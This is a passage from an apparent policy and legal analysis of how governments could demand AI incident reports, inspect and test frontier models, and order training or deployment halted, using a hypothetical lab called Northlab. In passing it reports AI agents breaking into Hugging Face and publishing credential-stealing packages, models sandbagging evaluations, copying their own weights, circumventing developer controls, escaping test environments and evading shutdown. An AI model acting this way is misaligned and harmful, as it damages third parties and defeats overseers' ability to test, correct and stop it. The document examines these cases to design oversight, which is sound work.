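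Even for larger models, the duty to report incidents is unreliable. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* attributes this to the definition of a serious incident, which legislators wrote for finished AI products and never adapted when they added rules on the underlying models. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. OpenAI's agents damaged no physical object when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and "property" in the Act seems to mean physical objects. Read literally, the Act did not require OpenAI to report the break-in.

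The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as incidents. One of their examples is a model copying out its own weights. LawAI reasonably infers from this that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, but the guidelines do not bind companies or courts. The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market, and the model most responsible for the break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI probably had to report the break-in only because agents running on a second model, which went on sale on 9 July, also took part. It did not report an episode in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

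California's reporting law, SB 53, has a higher threshold. As LawAI points out, three of its four kinds of reportable incident require physical harm to have already occurred, so a foreign state could steal a frontier model's weights without triggering a report. The law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, twelve times the number in Northlab's run. LawAI proposes that developers report observable events, such as unauthorised access to unreleased weights or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not anyone was harmed. It would also require them to report near misses, maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and keep the evidence for five years.

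Observable events are a better trigger for reporting than a developer's opinion of the risk. One event on LawAI's list, a model circumventing its developer's controls, could still generate a great many reports, because current models so often try to get around their instructions. A regulator could miss a serious report among the trivial ones, so it could ask for minor incidents in a monthly batch and serious ones within a day or two.

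Companies will report less if reporting gets them punished. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI suggests going further, with a safe harbour like aviation's that protects the reporter from sanctions. Full immunity seems too generous for AI, because a developer that had ignored its own security rules could escape punishment by reporting the violation. Protecting the report from use as evidence, while letting the regulator prove the violation by other means, would remove most of companies' fear of reporting.

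### Documents and interviews

A demand for documents can cover material that a company wrote before it knew anyone would ask for it, such as internal test results and engineers' messages about them. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documentation the Act requires it to keep, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the company. The formal request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt the Commission to make a request, but must give reasons.

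The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026 against any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that refusal alone can bring a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined €600 million for withholding a file. For Northlab, which sells nothing yet, the maximum would be €15 million, more than the cost of its whole run.

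Demands for documents don't uncover anything that nobody wrote down, and they depend on the company to search honestly. They can also be too broad. A regulator that asks for "all safety records" may receive a million pages, so it is better to name the logs it wants.

In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that required hotels, under threat of jail, to show their guest registers to any police officer who asked. The Court ruled that hotels must have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they are punished for refusing it. It accepted that officers who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. An AI statute could similarly let a company contest a demand but forbid it to delete anything in the meantime.

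Interviews reveal what the files omit, for instance that everyone on the team knew a test was too easy, but they are limited to what people know and are willing to say. Article 91 applies to providers and gives the Commission no power to summon an individual researcher. A national statute could grant that power. It could also protect researchers against dismissal and give them the right to a lawyer of their choice, since the company's lawyer works for the company.

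Some people will have good reason to stay silent. In the United States a company cannot invoke the privilege against self-incrimination, so it must hand over its records even if they prove an offence, but its employees can refuse to give testimony that might incriminate them. EU law gives companies some protection. Since *Orkem v Commission* (1989), officials investigating cartels may compel a company to supply facts and existing documents but may not make it admit an infringement. In 2021 the Court of Justice gave individuals a right to silence where their answers could expose them to sanctions of a criminal nature.

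A statute can avoid this problem by compelling the answers and forbidding prosecutors to use them against the speaker. In *Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that the law obliged a company director to give inspectors. American law requires this protection to cover any evidence that prosecutors find by following up the answers, which can ruin a later prosecution. That risk is probably worth taking when the regulator has three weeks to find out whether a model is dangerous. The ban on possession in H.R. 10538 would give the people who know most about a dangerous model another reason to stay silent.

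Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer. American and English law extend it to a company's in-house lawyers, but in *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2010) the Court of Justice refused to do so in EU competition investigations. Privilege covers requests for advice and the advice given, but not the underlying facts, so a developer cannot hide a test result by attaching it to a letter to counsel. If inspectors and the developer disagree about whether a file is privileged, the inspectors should put it unread into a sealed envelope for a judge to open.

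### Access to the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can test a model itself after consulting the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which is made up of member state representatives. It can do so if a company's answers under Article 91 are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to run the tests. It can request access through the kind of API that customers pay to use or through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a company that refuses faces the same fines as under Article 91. The Commission has separate powers to restrict or withdraw a model that does badly in the tests.

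The Commission has tried to turn the short, general phrase about technical means into a list. Its draft implementing regulation of 12 March 2026 named the model's weights, the hosting infrastructure, inspection of the system's state, and every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. It would also let the Commission make a provider switch off logging that could track the evaluation. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the list because it limits the risk of long legal battles over access. He wrote for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology.

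A provider could still object that a regulation cannot add a power that the Act lacks. Most of that objection fails because the word "including" makes source code only an example. The objection would be stronger if officials wanted to take away a copy of the weights, because inspecting a model on the company's machines is a way of testing it, while removing a copy creates a new risk of theft.

Testers can miss a great deal if they have only the access that customers have. Uuk cites the evaluator METR, which reported that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model could not rule out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. He also wants testers to have both the finished model and a version without safety measures. That is reasonable, because a filter that blocks questions about weapons prevents testers from seeing the answers that someone who got past it would receive. A developer that publishes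 its model's weights, as Northlab plans to, cannot stop users from removing the filter.

His other criticisms concern procedure. The draft looked back only 12 months to judge whether an expert was independent of the industry, and it did not require experts to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency looks back three years and the European Food Safety Authority five. Uuk accepts that few people are qualified, so he would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028 if they cut their current ties. He would also bar them from joining a provider for a year after they finish. This is a fair compromise, although former colleagues may judge each other's models while the Commission is setting its first precedents.

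The draft also let the Commission decide how long an evaluation lasts, did not provide for publishing the results, and did not protect the identity of a business that complains about the model it depends on. It mentioned periodic penalties, which grow for as long as a company refuses to comply, but did not specify when or how the Commission could impose them. This may be the most serious omission for a short training run, because a company that has decided to accept a single fine gains nothing by complying late.

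Uuk says little about the safety of developers' secrets, which is probably their biggest worry. Turning off the provider's logs stops the provider from adapting the model to the test, but also removes the record that would show whether an evaluator had copied something. The evaluators should therefore keep their own tamper-proof log and give it to the provider afterwards. Article 78 of the Act obliges officials to protect trade secrets and source code, but allows some sharing with foreign regulators. In the United States, an agency that discloses data after promising confidentiality may have to pay compensation, because the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984).

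Sources disagree on how early the Commission can test a model. Stan reports that it can evaluate models before release. LawAI is more cautious because it is uncertain whether the Act applies to models still in development. It mentions the view that a model intended for the EU market must comply from the start, but that enforcement can begin only at launch. If that view is right, the Commission could use Article 92 on an openly published model only after its release, when testing could no longer prevent its spread.

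### The British clause

Britain's AI Security Institute has more than 100 specialists, but no statute obliges companies to give them access. In a ministerial statement of 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament that the government had been working with the laboratories and the United States to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Because the government has to negotiate this access, it could lose it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed the lack of statutory access powers among ten gaps in British law, along with the absence of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt deployment.

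A week after his statement, on 19 October, the government tabled an amendment on AI to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The Bill updates rules that Westminster Brief says apply to energy, health, transport, drinking water, digital infrastructure and some digital service providers. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the government aims to understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent a repeat. It says the details will follow in secondary legislation after consultation with industry.

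Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes much broader powers. On her account, the new clause gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies, test their platforms and make developers test their own models, with sanctions for those who refuse. A developer anywhere in the world could be covered as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre uses its model. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a clause with a modest purpose may be broadly worded, but a court would start from the wording.

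Smith complains that the government introduced the clause at the last stage for substantive amendments, which left one day for real scrutiny. She also warns that companies may hold models back from Britain. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because Britain had no inspection power over AI developers when those delays occurred, so something else must have caused them.

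It is acceptable to let ministers decide the format of a report, but much less acceptable to let them decide which facts justify an inspection. If the regulations let officials inspect whenever they find it useful, they will have the same weakness as the stop-and-search power that failed in *Gillan*. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, instead proposed a clause listed in UK Parliament's published amendments as "AI Security Institute: standards, inspection and enforcement powers". It would at least have tied the powers to the body that has the testers.

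Neither version would obviously help with Northlab. Its model does not supply a power station or hospital, and sharing a hall with a hospital's computers does not make it the hospital's supplier. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November. The Bill was still before Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

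### Entering the premises

Inspectors who enter a laboratory can check the company's account by counting the chips, seeing which racks are running and finding undisclosed machines. They cannot tell what a computation is doing by looking at the hardware, and they will miss anything the company runs elsewhere. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act do not allow entry.

American law generally requires a warrant for an inspection if the owner objects, but not a suspicion of crime. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), a San Francisco tenant had refused to let housing inspectors into his home without a warrant. The Supreme Court agreed that they needed one, but held that a judge could issue it based on reasonable general standards, such as the age of the buildings in an area, without evidence about the particular flat. *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) applied this to workplace safety inspections.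 An agency can therefore get a warrant by showing that it picked the company under a neutral plan, such as one that covers every developer above a certain size once a year.

Closely regulated industries are an exception to the warrant requirement. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court upheld a warrantless police inspection of a Brooklyn junkyard. The state had a substantial interest in stopping car theft and needed unannounced visits to do it, and its statute told owners what to expect and limited the time, place and scope of the search. A legislature that tried to add AI to this class might not succeed. The majority in *Patel* counted only four industries that the Court had ever recognised as closely regulated: selling liquor, dealing in firearms, mining and running an automobile junkyard. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one poses no clear and significant risk to the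 public. Frontier AI might pose such a risk, but it has no long history of close regulation. If a regulator relied on the exception, a court could throw out its evidence years later.

The European Convention on Human Rights gives a company's offices some of the protection it gives the home. In *Société Colas Est and Others v. France* (2002), competition inspectors had raided 56 construction companies simultaneously and taken thousands of documents without a judge's permission. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the inspectors had very wide powers under the law and no warrant to limit them. *Delta Pekárny v. the Czech Republic* (2014) concerned an unannounced inspection of a bakery company. The Court held that an inspection without a warrant may still comply with the Convention if a domestic court can review it effectively afterwards, including the facts that led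 to it, but found that the Czech courts had not done this.

One entry power could satisfy both systems:

> (1) An inspector may enter business premises used for a registered or registrable AI project with a warrant from a judge, who must find that specific facts, or a published and neutral inspection plan, justify the visit. (2) The warrant must name the premises, the machines and the purpose, and expires after ten days. (3) An inspector may enter without a warrant only if waiting for one would probably endanger life or allow someone to destroy evidence. A court must review the facts behind such an entry within 48 hours.

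The plan in paragraph 1 follows *Barlow's*, and the review in paragraph 3 covers what the Czech courts left out. If registrable projects were not included, a developer could avoid inspection by failing to register.

### Resident inspectors and surveillance of researchers

An inspector who visits for a day sees only that day's work. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) proposes something similar for AI companies. A resident inspector can notice that a team has changed direction or that a machine is running at odd hours, which no annual report would mention. But inspectors who work alongside the staff for years may adopt the staff's point of view. A statute should require that inspectors be rotated, keep what they learn secret and not join the company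 afterwards.

Scher asks how governments could check that nobody is doing research that an international agreement has banned. He lists 28 possible mechanisms, says some may turn out to be undesirable, and leaves open which research a government should ban. The table lists seven of these mechanisms, roughly from least to most intrusive.

| Mechanism | What inspectors would learn | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
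| Signed statements from several employees | Whether staff will vouch that no banned research is under way | Executives' certification of company accounts under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act |
| Registration of research plans | Which experiments a laboratory intends to run | Ethics review of research on people |
| Code review by an AI system | Which code or experiments look like violations | Automated checks for bugs and security flaws |
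| Resident auditors | What the organisation does from day to day | Inspectors at nuclear plants |
| Monitoring software on work devices | What each researcher does on a computer | Software that companies use to prevent data leaks |
| Secured workplaces without personal devices | Whether researchers are evading the monitoring | Rooms for handling classified material |
| Sting operations | Who accepts an offer of illegal work | Drug and terrorism investigations |

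Code review by an AI system is the most promising of these for a domestic regulator, because it could report violations without showing a human inspector the rest of the company's code. The difficulties, according to Scher, are making sure that the system reviews all the code and that it has not been tricked or sabotaged.

Monitoring software intrudes much more on private life. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his messages. The national courts had not checked whether he knew in advance how extensive the monitoring would be, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. A statute that requires such software would have to require notice to the people monitored, exclude private accounts, restrict who may read the records and set a date for deleting them. The software would still not detect ideas that someone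 works out on paper.

Small experiments are nearly as hard to find. Scher cites an analysis of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two openly published models, which found that about half of the innovations behind them needed less computing than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of that size. Inspectors are helped by the fact that many ideas work in small trials but fail in large ones, so a serious project eventually needs more hardware. There are also few experts, perhaps tens of thousands. Scher guesses that a criminal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its earlier level, but he calls the figure speculative, and it depends on researchers believing that they would get caught.

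A rule that researchers submit their results for review before publishing them would do the most harm to open science. American law already keeps nuclear weapons designs secret by default and can block the publication of some patent applications. Computer scientists, by contrast, often develop their code in public from the start, and Scher acknowledges that this would have to change in high-risk fields. Reviewers would have to predict what a result might lead to, which he calls inherently difficult, and an official who fears approving a dangerous paper will tend to hold back harmless ones. Outside researchers would then have fewer published methods to check for mistakes, including those that affect safety. A country that has not banned any research does not need such a rule, and one that has should limit it to the banned topics and those closely related to them.

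AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. Software agents are easier to copy and hide than people, but monitoring them raises fewer legal objections, as Scher notes. A regulator could read an agent's record of its experiments without the very good reason it would need to read an engineer's messages. The record also contains whatever the engineer typed to the agent, so the privacy rules should cover that part.

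Whistleblowers may still be the cheapest source of information. Scher's model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the sanctions it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A regulator that collects few fines would need another way to fund the rewards, and paying for reports attracts some false ones. But Northlab's regulator knows about the run only because an employee came forward.

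### A first inspection at Northlab

Suppose Northlab's country has enacted the entry power above, along with powers to demand documents, compel interviews and test models. On day 40 the regulator takes three steps that don't slow the training run. It orders Northlab to preserve its checkpoints, logs and messages, demands the results of all tests for dangerous capabilities within 48 hours, and interviews the employee, who names the checkpoint and the test that caused the alarm.

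On day 41, a judge issues a warrant based on the interview. It covers Northlab's offices and its racks in the data hall, but not the hospital's machines. It also requires an engineer from the company that owns the hall to accompany the inspectors, because disconnecting the wrong cable could do more immediate harm than the model. If Northlab had begun deleting files, the inspectors could have entered immediately without a warrant and justified the entry to a court within 48 hours.

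The inspectors enter on day 42 and copy the logs, but they leave the weights in place and test the checkpoint on Northlab's own hardware. If the tests occupy 64 of the 4,000 chips for four days, they use 6,144 chip-hours, about 0.1 per cent of the run. At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, they cost roughly $15,000, which the state can easily refund. Northlab's engineers could try to substitute a weaker model, so the inspectors compute a fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents, and compare it with the one Northlab's systems recorded when they saved the checkpoint.

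The officers' only power over the copy abroad is to order Northlab to disclose where it is, who has opened it and what its fingerprint is. If Northlab lies, the officers may not find out.

If the testers show by the end of day 45 that the model gives workable help with a weapon, the regulator has evidence of a credible risk with 15 days of training left. If they find nothing, the regulator should tell Northlab the result, delete the material it no longer needs, and test again shortly before day 60. The second test is needed because four days is a short time for testing, the model may have underperformed on purpose, and the checkpoint is not the model that Northlab means to publish.

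## Ordering research or training to stop

Suppose the tests show that Northlab's model gives workable help with a weapon. If Northlab were only ordered to "stop the project", its engineers would not know whether they could save their work first, keep testing the model, or ever start again. A halt order therefore has to state which activity stops and at what point, how long the stop lasts and what ends it, and what the developer must keep.

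### Where officials can interrupt the work

Perez argues that the phrase "kill switch", which suggests a single button, hides the real difficulty of stopping AI agents. Many actors share control over an agent, and a capable system may find a way around an attempt to stop it. He describes an agent as a language model combined with sensors, tools, actuators (devices that act on the physical world), credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. Officials could intervene at any of these parts, but the activity may continue through the others.

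| Part of the system | How to interrupt it | What may carry on |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stop it from producing answers | Programs that the agent has already started |
| Sensors and tools | Cut off its data feeds, web access or ability to run code | Whatever it can do with the remaining tools |
| Actuators | Disconnect the vehicle, valve or robot arm | Everything it does online |
| Credentials | Cancel its passwords and access keys | Accounts that it has opened for itself |
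| Cloud infrastructure | Cut the power or network to its machines | Copies on another provider's machines |
| Users | Block one account, or all of them | The developer's own internal use |

The order also has to go to someone who can carry it out. In July 2026, Hugging Face could block OpenAI's agents from its own systems but could not switch them off. Perez proposes a duty to keep a working means of stopping an agent at each site where someone can halt it, and an emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level. That power would let an official who had traced an attack to a data centre order its operator to cut off the machines before anyone had identified the developer.

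A training run is easier to stop because the developer can save it and resume later. Engineers store the weights, along with the settings and running totals the training software needs to continue. Developers do this routinely because hardware fails. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, it counted 466 interruptions in 54 days, or nearly nine a day. If a developer told a court that a pause would ruin its run, it would have to explain why the run had survived earlier interruptions.

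An order against "training" might not cover later tuning, so the order should pause every process that changes the model's weights. It should also apply to copies of the model, or Northlab could resume the run on other machines an hour later.

### How other safety laws stop dangerous work

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, when a workplace inspector finds an imminent danger, the US Secretary of Labor can ask a court to keep people out of the dangerous area. The order cannot exclude people needed to remove the danger or to keep a continuous process ready to resume, and it lasts at most five days if the judge issues it without hearing the employer. Going to court first protects employers from hasty inspectors, but lets the danger continue for hours or days. Congress accepted this delay for factories but allowed mine inspectors to order everyone out immediately.

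The Clean Air Act takes a middle course. When pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment", the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) must normally sue, but it may issue an order itself if a lawsuit would be too slow. The order takes effect immediately and expires after 60 days unless the agency has sued by then. In May 2021 the EPA used this power to shut the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, which had sprayed oil over nearby homes. The government sued just before the 60 days ran out. This arrangement would suit an AI regulator well, but 60 days is far too long for a first order because Northlab's entire run takes 60 days.

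Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, a British inspector who believes that an activity involves a risk of serious personal injury can serve a prohibition notice on the person in control of it, without going to court and even if the danger is not imminent. The notice can take effect at once, and can cover an activity that has not started yet. It must specify what creates the risk, and the activity may resume once the problem is fixed. The notice has no expiry date, so an employer who cannot fix the problem may have to stop the activity indefinitely.

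The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how such an open-ended halt can work. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) at first only ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the design. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed, killing 157 people. Three days later, after satellite data and wreckage showed similarities between the two flights, the FAA grounded the aircraft. Other countries had already done so.

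The FAA's order covered two variants of one aircraft and let airlines apply for permits to move empty planes, for example to storage or repair. It set no end date. In November 2020 the agency rescinded it and set conditions for each plane's return, including new flight-control software, wiring changes, a sensor test and a flight without passengers. Pilots had to train in a simulator. The grounding lasted 20 months. Ten months in, Boeing estimated its cost at more than $18 billion.

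An AI regulator could require specific fixes before lifting a halt, as the FAA did with the Boeing 737 MAX, but it would have more trouble deciding what to require. Investigators knew which software had pushed the planes' noses down. It may be impossible to find the cause of a dangerous capability in a model's weights, so a regulator would often have to settle for tests of the model's behavior.

### When a halt covers a whole industry

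After an accident at one company, a regulator may want to stop everyone doing similar work. The US Department of the Interior did so in May 2010, five weeks after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people and started an enormous spill. It suspended new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months, which stopped work on 33 wells. Hornbeck Offshore Services, which supplied vessels to the rigs, sued along with other firms.

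In June, Judge Martin Feldman blocked the moratorium in *Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar*. He objected that the government's report on the accident did not explain why one rig's failure meant that every rig in deep water was dangerous, or why deep water began at 500 feet when parts of the report used 1,000. The report had also given the impression that outside engineers supported the moratorium, when they had reviewed only the report's other recommendations. Feldman did not deny that the government could suspend dangerous drilling.

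The department withdrew the order in July and issued another, which was to run until the end of November. The new order covered rigs by the type of equipment they used to prevent a blowout, and the department explained much more fully why companies could not yet contain another spill. It stopped largely the same rigs. The department lifted this second moratorium early, in October 2010. Feldman held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because his injunction had forbidden only the first moratorium.

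Hornbeck does not rule out an industry-wide halt in AI, but the regulator would have to show what the halted projects have in common. Suppose that agents escape from one laboratory's test environment. Pausing every training run above 10^25 operations would repeat the mistake of the 500-foot threshold, because the size of a run does not show that the laboratory has the same weakness. The regulator could instead suspend tests that use the same isolation software at every laboratory. A broader pause would need evidence about frontier training in general, which would be easier to gather before an accident than in the five weeks after one.

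### The measures in the AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from producing answers, end all users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to take any of these steps, or other action proportionate to the incident.

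The bill also directs the Secretary to consider requiring milder controls. A developer might have to be able to throttle the model by slowing its answers, limiting access or reducing its computing power. It might also have to be able to disable one capability, or move operations that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Such a fallback is especially valuable for a hospital or power company, since an abrupt shutdown could do more damage than the model. Perez similarly notes that an unnecessary emergency stop on an escalator can injure riders.

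After receiving an order, the developer would have to preserve the weights and the telemetry (the automatic records of how the system ran), notify operators and users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The Secretary would then have to verify this through an audit, inspection or other forensic review. These are good provisions, and the verification matters most because a company may mistakenly believe it has shut down every copy.

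A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day. That is a large sum for a developer that barely meets the bill's revenue test of $500 million a year, but one that earns more than $7.3 billion a year from its model could pay the penalty out of that revenue and carry on. The Attorney General could also seek a court order, which would probably worry such a company more.

Another clause weakens the duty to have a working switch. Under the bill, a "technical defect that results in a violation" does not count as a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This grace period is reasonable for a late report caused by a software fault, but it also applies to the emergency orders. A developer whose shutdown mechanism failed during an attack could therefore avoid any penalty by repairing it four weeks later. The drafters could fix this by excluding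 emergency orders from the grace period.

The bill does not mention training. Its four measures concern a model that people or programs are already using. It also defines covered technology as a system "developed" with a certain amount of computing power, which fits a finished model better than one still in training. The Secretary could argue that "action proportionate" to an incident includes pausing the training of a successor model. But a court might limit those words to measures like the four listed, as the Supreme Court did with "other measures" in the eviction case.

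The bill also does not set a maximum length for an order or say what would end it. A developer could ask the Secretary to reconsider, or go to court, but it would not know what fix to offer to get the order lifted. Perez found that none of the forty AI instruments he surveyed fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. He considers the staged return of Anthropic's models in June 2026 an example of the structured reopening that these instruments neglect.

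### California's plans for shutdowns and speed limits

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which included stopping the training of a covered model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that an executive order he issued in September 2026, after a summer of incidents with AI agents, revived the kill switch he had rejected.

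The order also convened four experts, who advised the state on a report published on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends that companies develop verified protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It also recommends independent testing during training as well as before and after release. Testing during training would help with the hardest part of a halt, since officials would already have results from the run they might stop.

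Another recommendation is a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the summary describes as an AI model designing its own successor "without human input". Charlie Bullock of LawAI called this a ban, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). The two descriptions are compatible because a cap set at zero is a ban. But if the legislature copied the summary's wording into a statute, a laboratory could escape the cap by having an engineer approve each design after only a cursory look.

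The recommendations are not law, but on 7 December, the first day of the new legislative session, state lawmakers introduced several bills that would enact them and in places go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a package that includes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans. Xavier Becerra, who becomes governor in January, has promised to move quickly.

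Assembly Bill 1 contains the shutdown power. It would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or make a company disclose information about one, according to the Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026). Developers would have to report such incidents within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also place state-assigned evaluators inside developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research. These evaluators could tell the agency what was happening before it issued an order, and later whether the company had obeyed it.

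Senate Bill 27 would slow AI research without stopping it. *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes two limits that would start on 1 April 2027. One would cap the share of a company's computing power that it may spend on frontier research, including training. The other would impose a waiting period after the last change to a new model's weights. During this period, the company could sell the model, test it, train it further and use it for safety work, but could not use it to help build better models. Both limits would apply only to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research in the past year.

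The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank for now. Because the cap is a percentage, it would slow a company down only while the company could not buy chips fast enough to offset it. For example, a company that uses 60 per cent of its million chips for research would have to cut its research chips from 600,000 to 300,000 under a 30 per cent cap, but it could get back to 600,000 by doubling its fleet. From July 2027, the Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of progress in other ways. This might close the gap, but it would leave an emergency agency to decide how fast AI research may advance.

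Lifland and colleagues advised one of the bill's sponsors and want it to pass, but they find serious weaknesses in it. The limits apply only to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, and better algorithms may soon let companies do the same research with smaller models. Companies could also choose how to measure their own computing power, and they would not need independent verification of their figures until October 2028. The delay in verification is probably the worst problem, because for 18 months the cap would mainly bind companies that want to obey it.

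Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, endorses both bills. A year earlier he would not have endorsed one like SB 27, because he feared that officials would apply it badly or too aggressively. He now thinks AI may be able to improve itself within a year and that doing nothing is riskier. Some employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also support the bills. But Congress may prevent California from enforcing them. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a bipartisan draft, not yet introduced, would override state laws on AI model development for three years.

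Most of this would not apply to Northlab even if it were in California, because its training run falls just short of the 10^25 operations that Mowshowitz gives as the threshold in AB 1, and the company is far too small for SB 27.

### Freedom of research

In Europe, Northlab could argue that a halt violates its freedom of research. Article 5(3) of the German Basic Law declares research free and, unlike the articles on most other basic rights, does not authorise parliament to restrict it. The German Constitutional Court still permits restrictions, but only if they are based on a statute and protect something else of constitutional rank, such as life and health. Protecting domestic companies from competition, or sparing the public an unsettling discovery, would not justify a halt.

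In 1973 the Court defined research broadly, as any serious and planned attempt to find the truth. That definition doesn't exclude a company's laboratory. But a company that repeats a known training method with more chips is mostly manufacturing a product, and the state can restrict business more easily than research. Northlab would have a stronger claim to protection for research if it were testing a new idea about how models learn.

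In 2010 the Court upheld strict rules on genetic engineering that also burdened scientists who grow modified plants, and accepted that parliament may act before scientists have established the long-term risks. The judgment is encouraging for regulators, but the rules mainly imposed a public register, duties of care and liability for damage. None of them stopped an experiment partway through, so a halt order would need stronger evidence than those rules did.

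Article 13 of the EU Charter can protect the means of research as well as the ideas, though it permits limits under the conditions in Article 52. In 2020 the Court of Justice ruled against a Hungarian law that had forced the Central European University to move most of its teaching from Budapest to Vienna. The court held that academic freedom extends to the institutions and infrastructure that scholars need. By that reasoning, shutting off a university's computing cluster interferes with its research even if everyone remains free to think and publish.

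A halt order is easier to defend if it stops a dangerous process but leaves scientists free to study the underlying questions. While the run is paused, Northlab's scientists could still study the saved model, look for the source of the dangerous capability and write about training methods. This work is also in the public interest, because the people who created the danger may be the best able to explain it. A ban on a whole topic, such as MIRI's proposed list of prohibited research, would not allow this kind of study and would be much harder to justify.

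### What a mistaken halt costs

If the regulator pauses Northlab's run for 14 days, 4,000 chips stand idle for a total of 1.34 million chip-hours. At the assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour, this costs $3.36 million, or 23 per cent of the price of the whole run. The company may lose less if it can let other customers use the chips during the pause. It may lose more if its lease ends on day 60 and somebody else has booked the chips, or if a rival releases a similar model first.

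The US Department of Transportation values a safety measure at around $13 million for each life it saves. On that scale, a halt costing $3.36 million roughly breaks even if it has a 2.6 per cent chance of preventing ten deaths, or a 0.26 per cent chance of preventing a hundred. This calculation leaves out the good that the model might have done and assumes that the halt prevents the harm, which it may not do if others are about to publish an equally dangerous model. Even so, it supports the sliding scale in the definition of credible risk, under which graver harm justifies acting on a lower probability.

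A pause is also much easier to reverse than most severe measures, since Northlab can resume from the exact point it had reached. This is a strong argument for a short halt, but it weakens as the halt gets longer. After two weeks Northlab has lost money and some time. After a year its engineers may have left, its investors may have given up and its model may be obsolete, even though the saved file is intact. Each extension should therefore require better evidence than the last.

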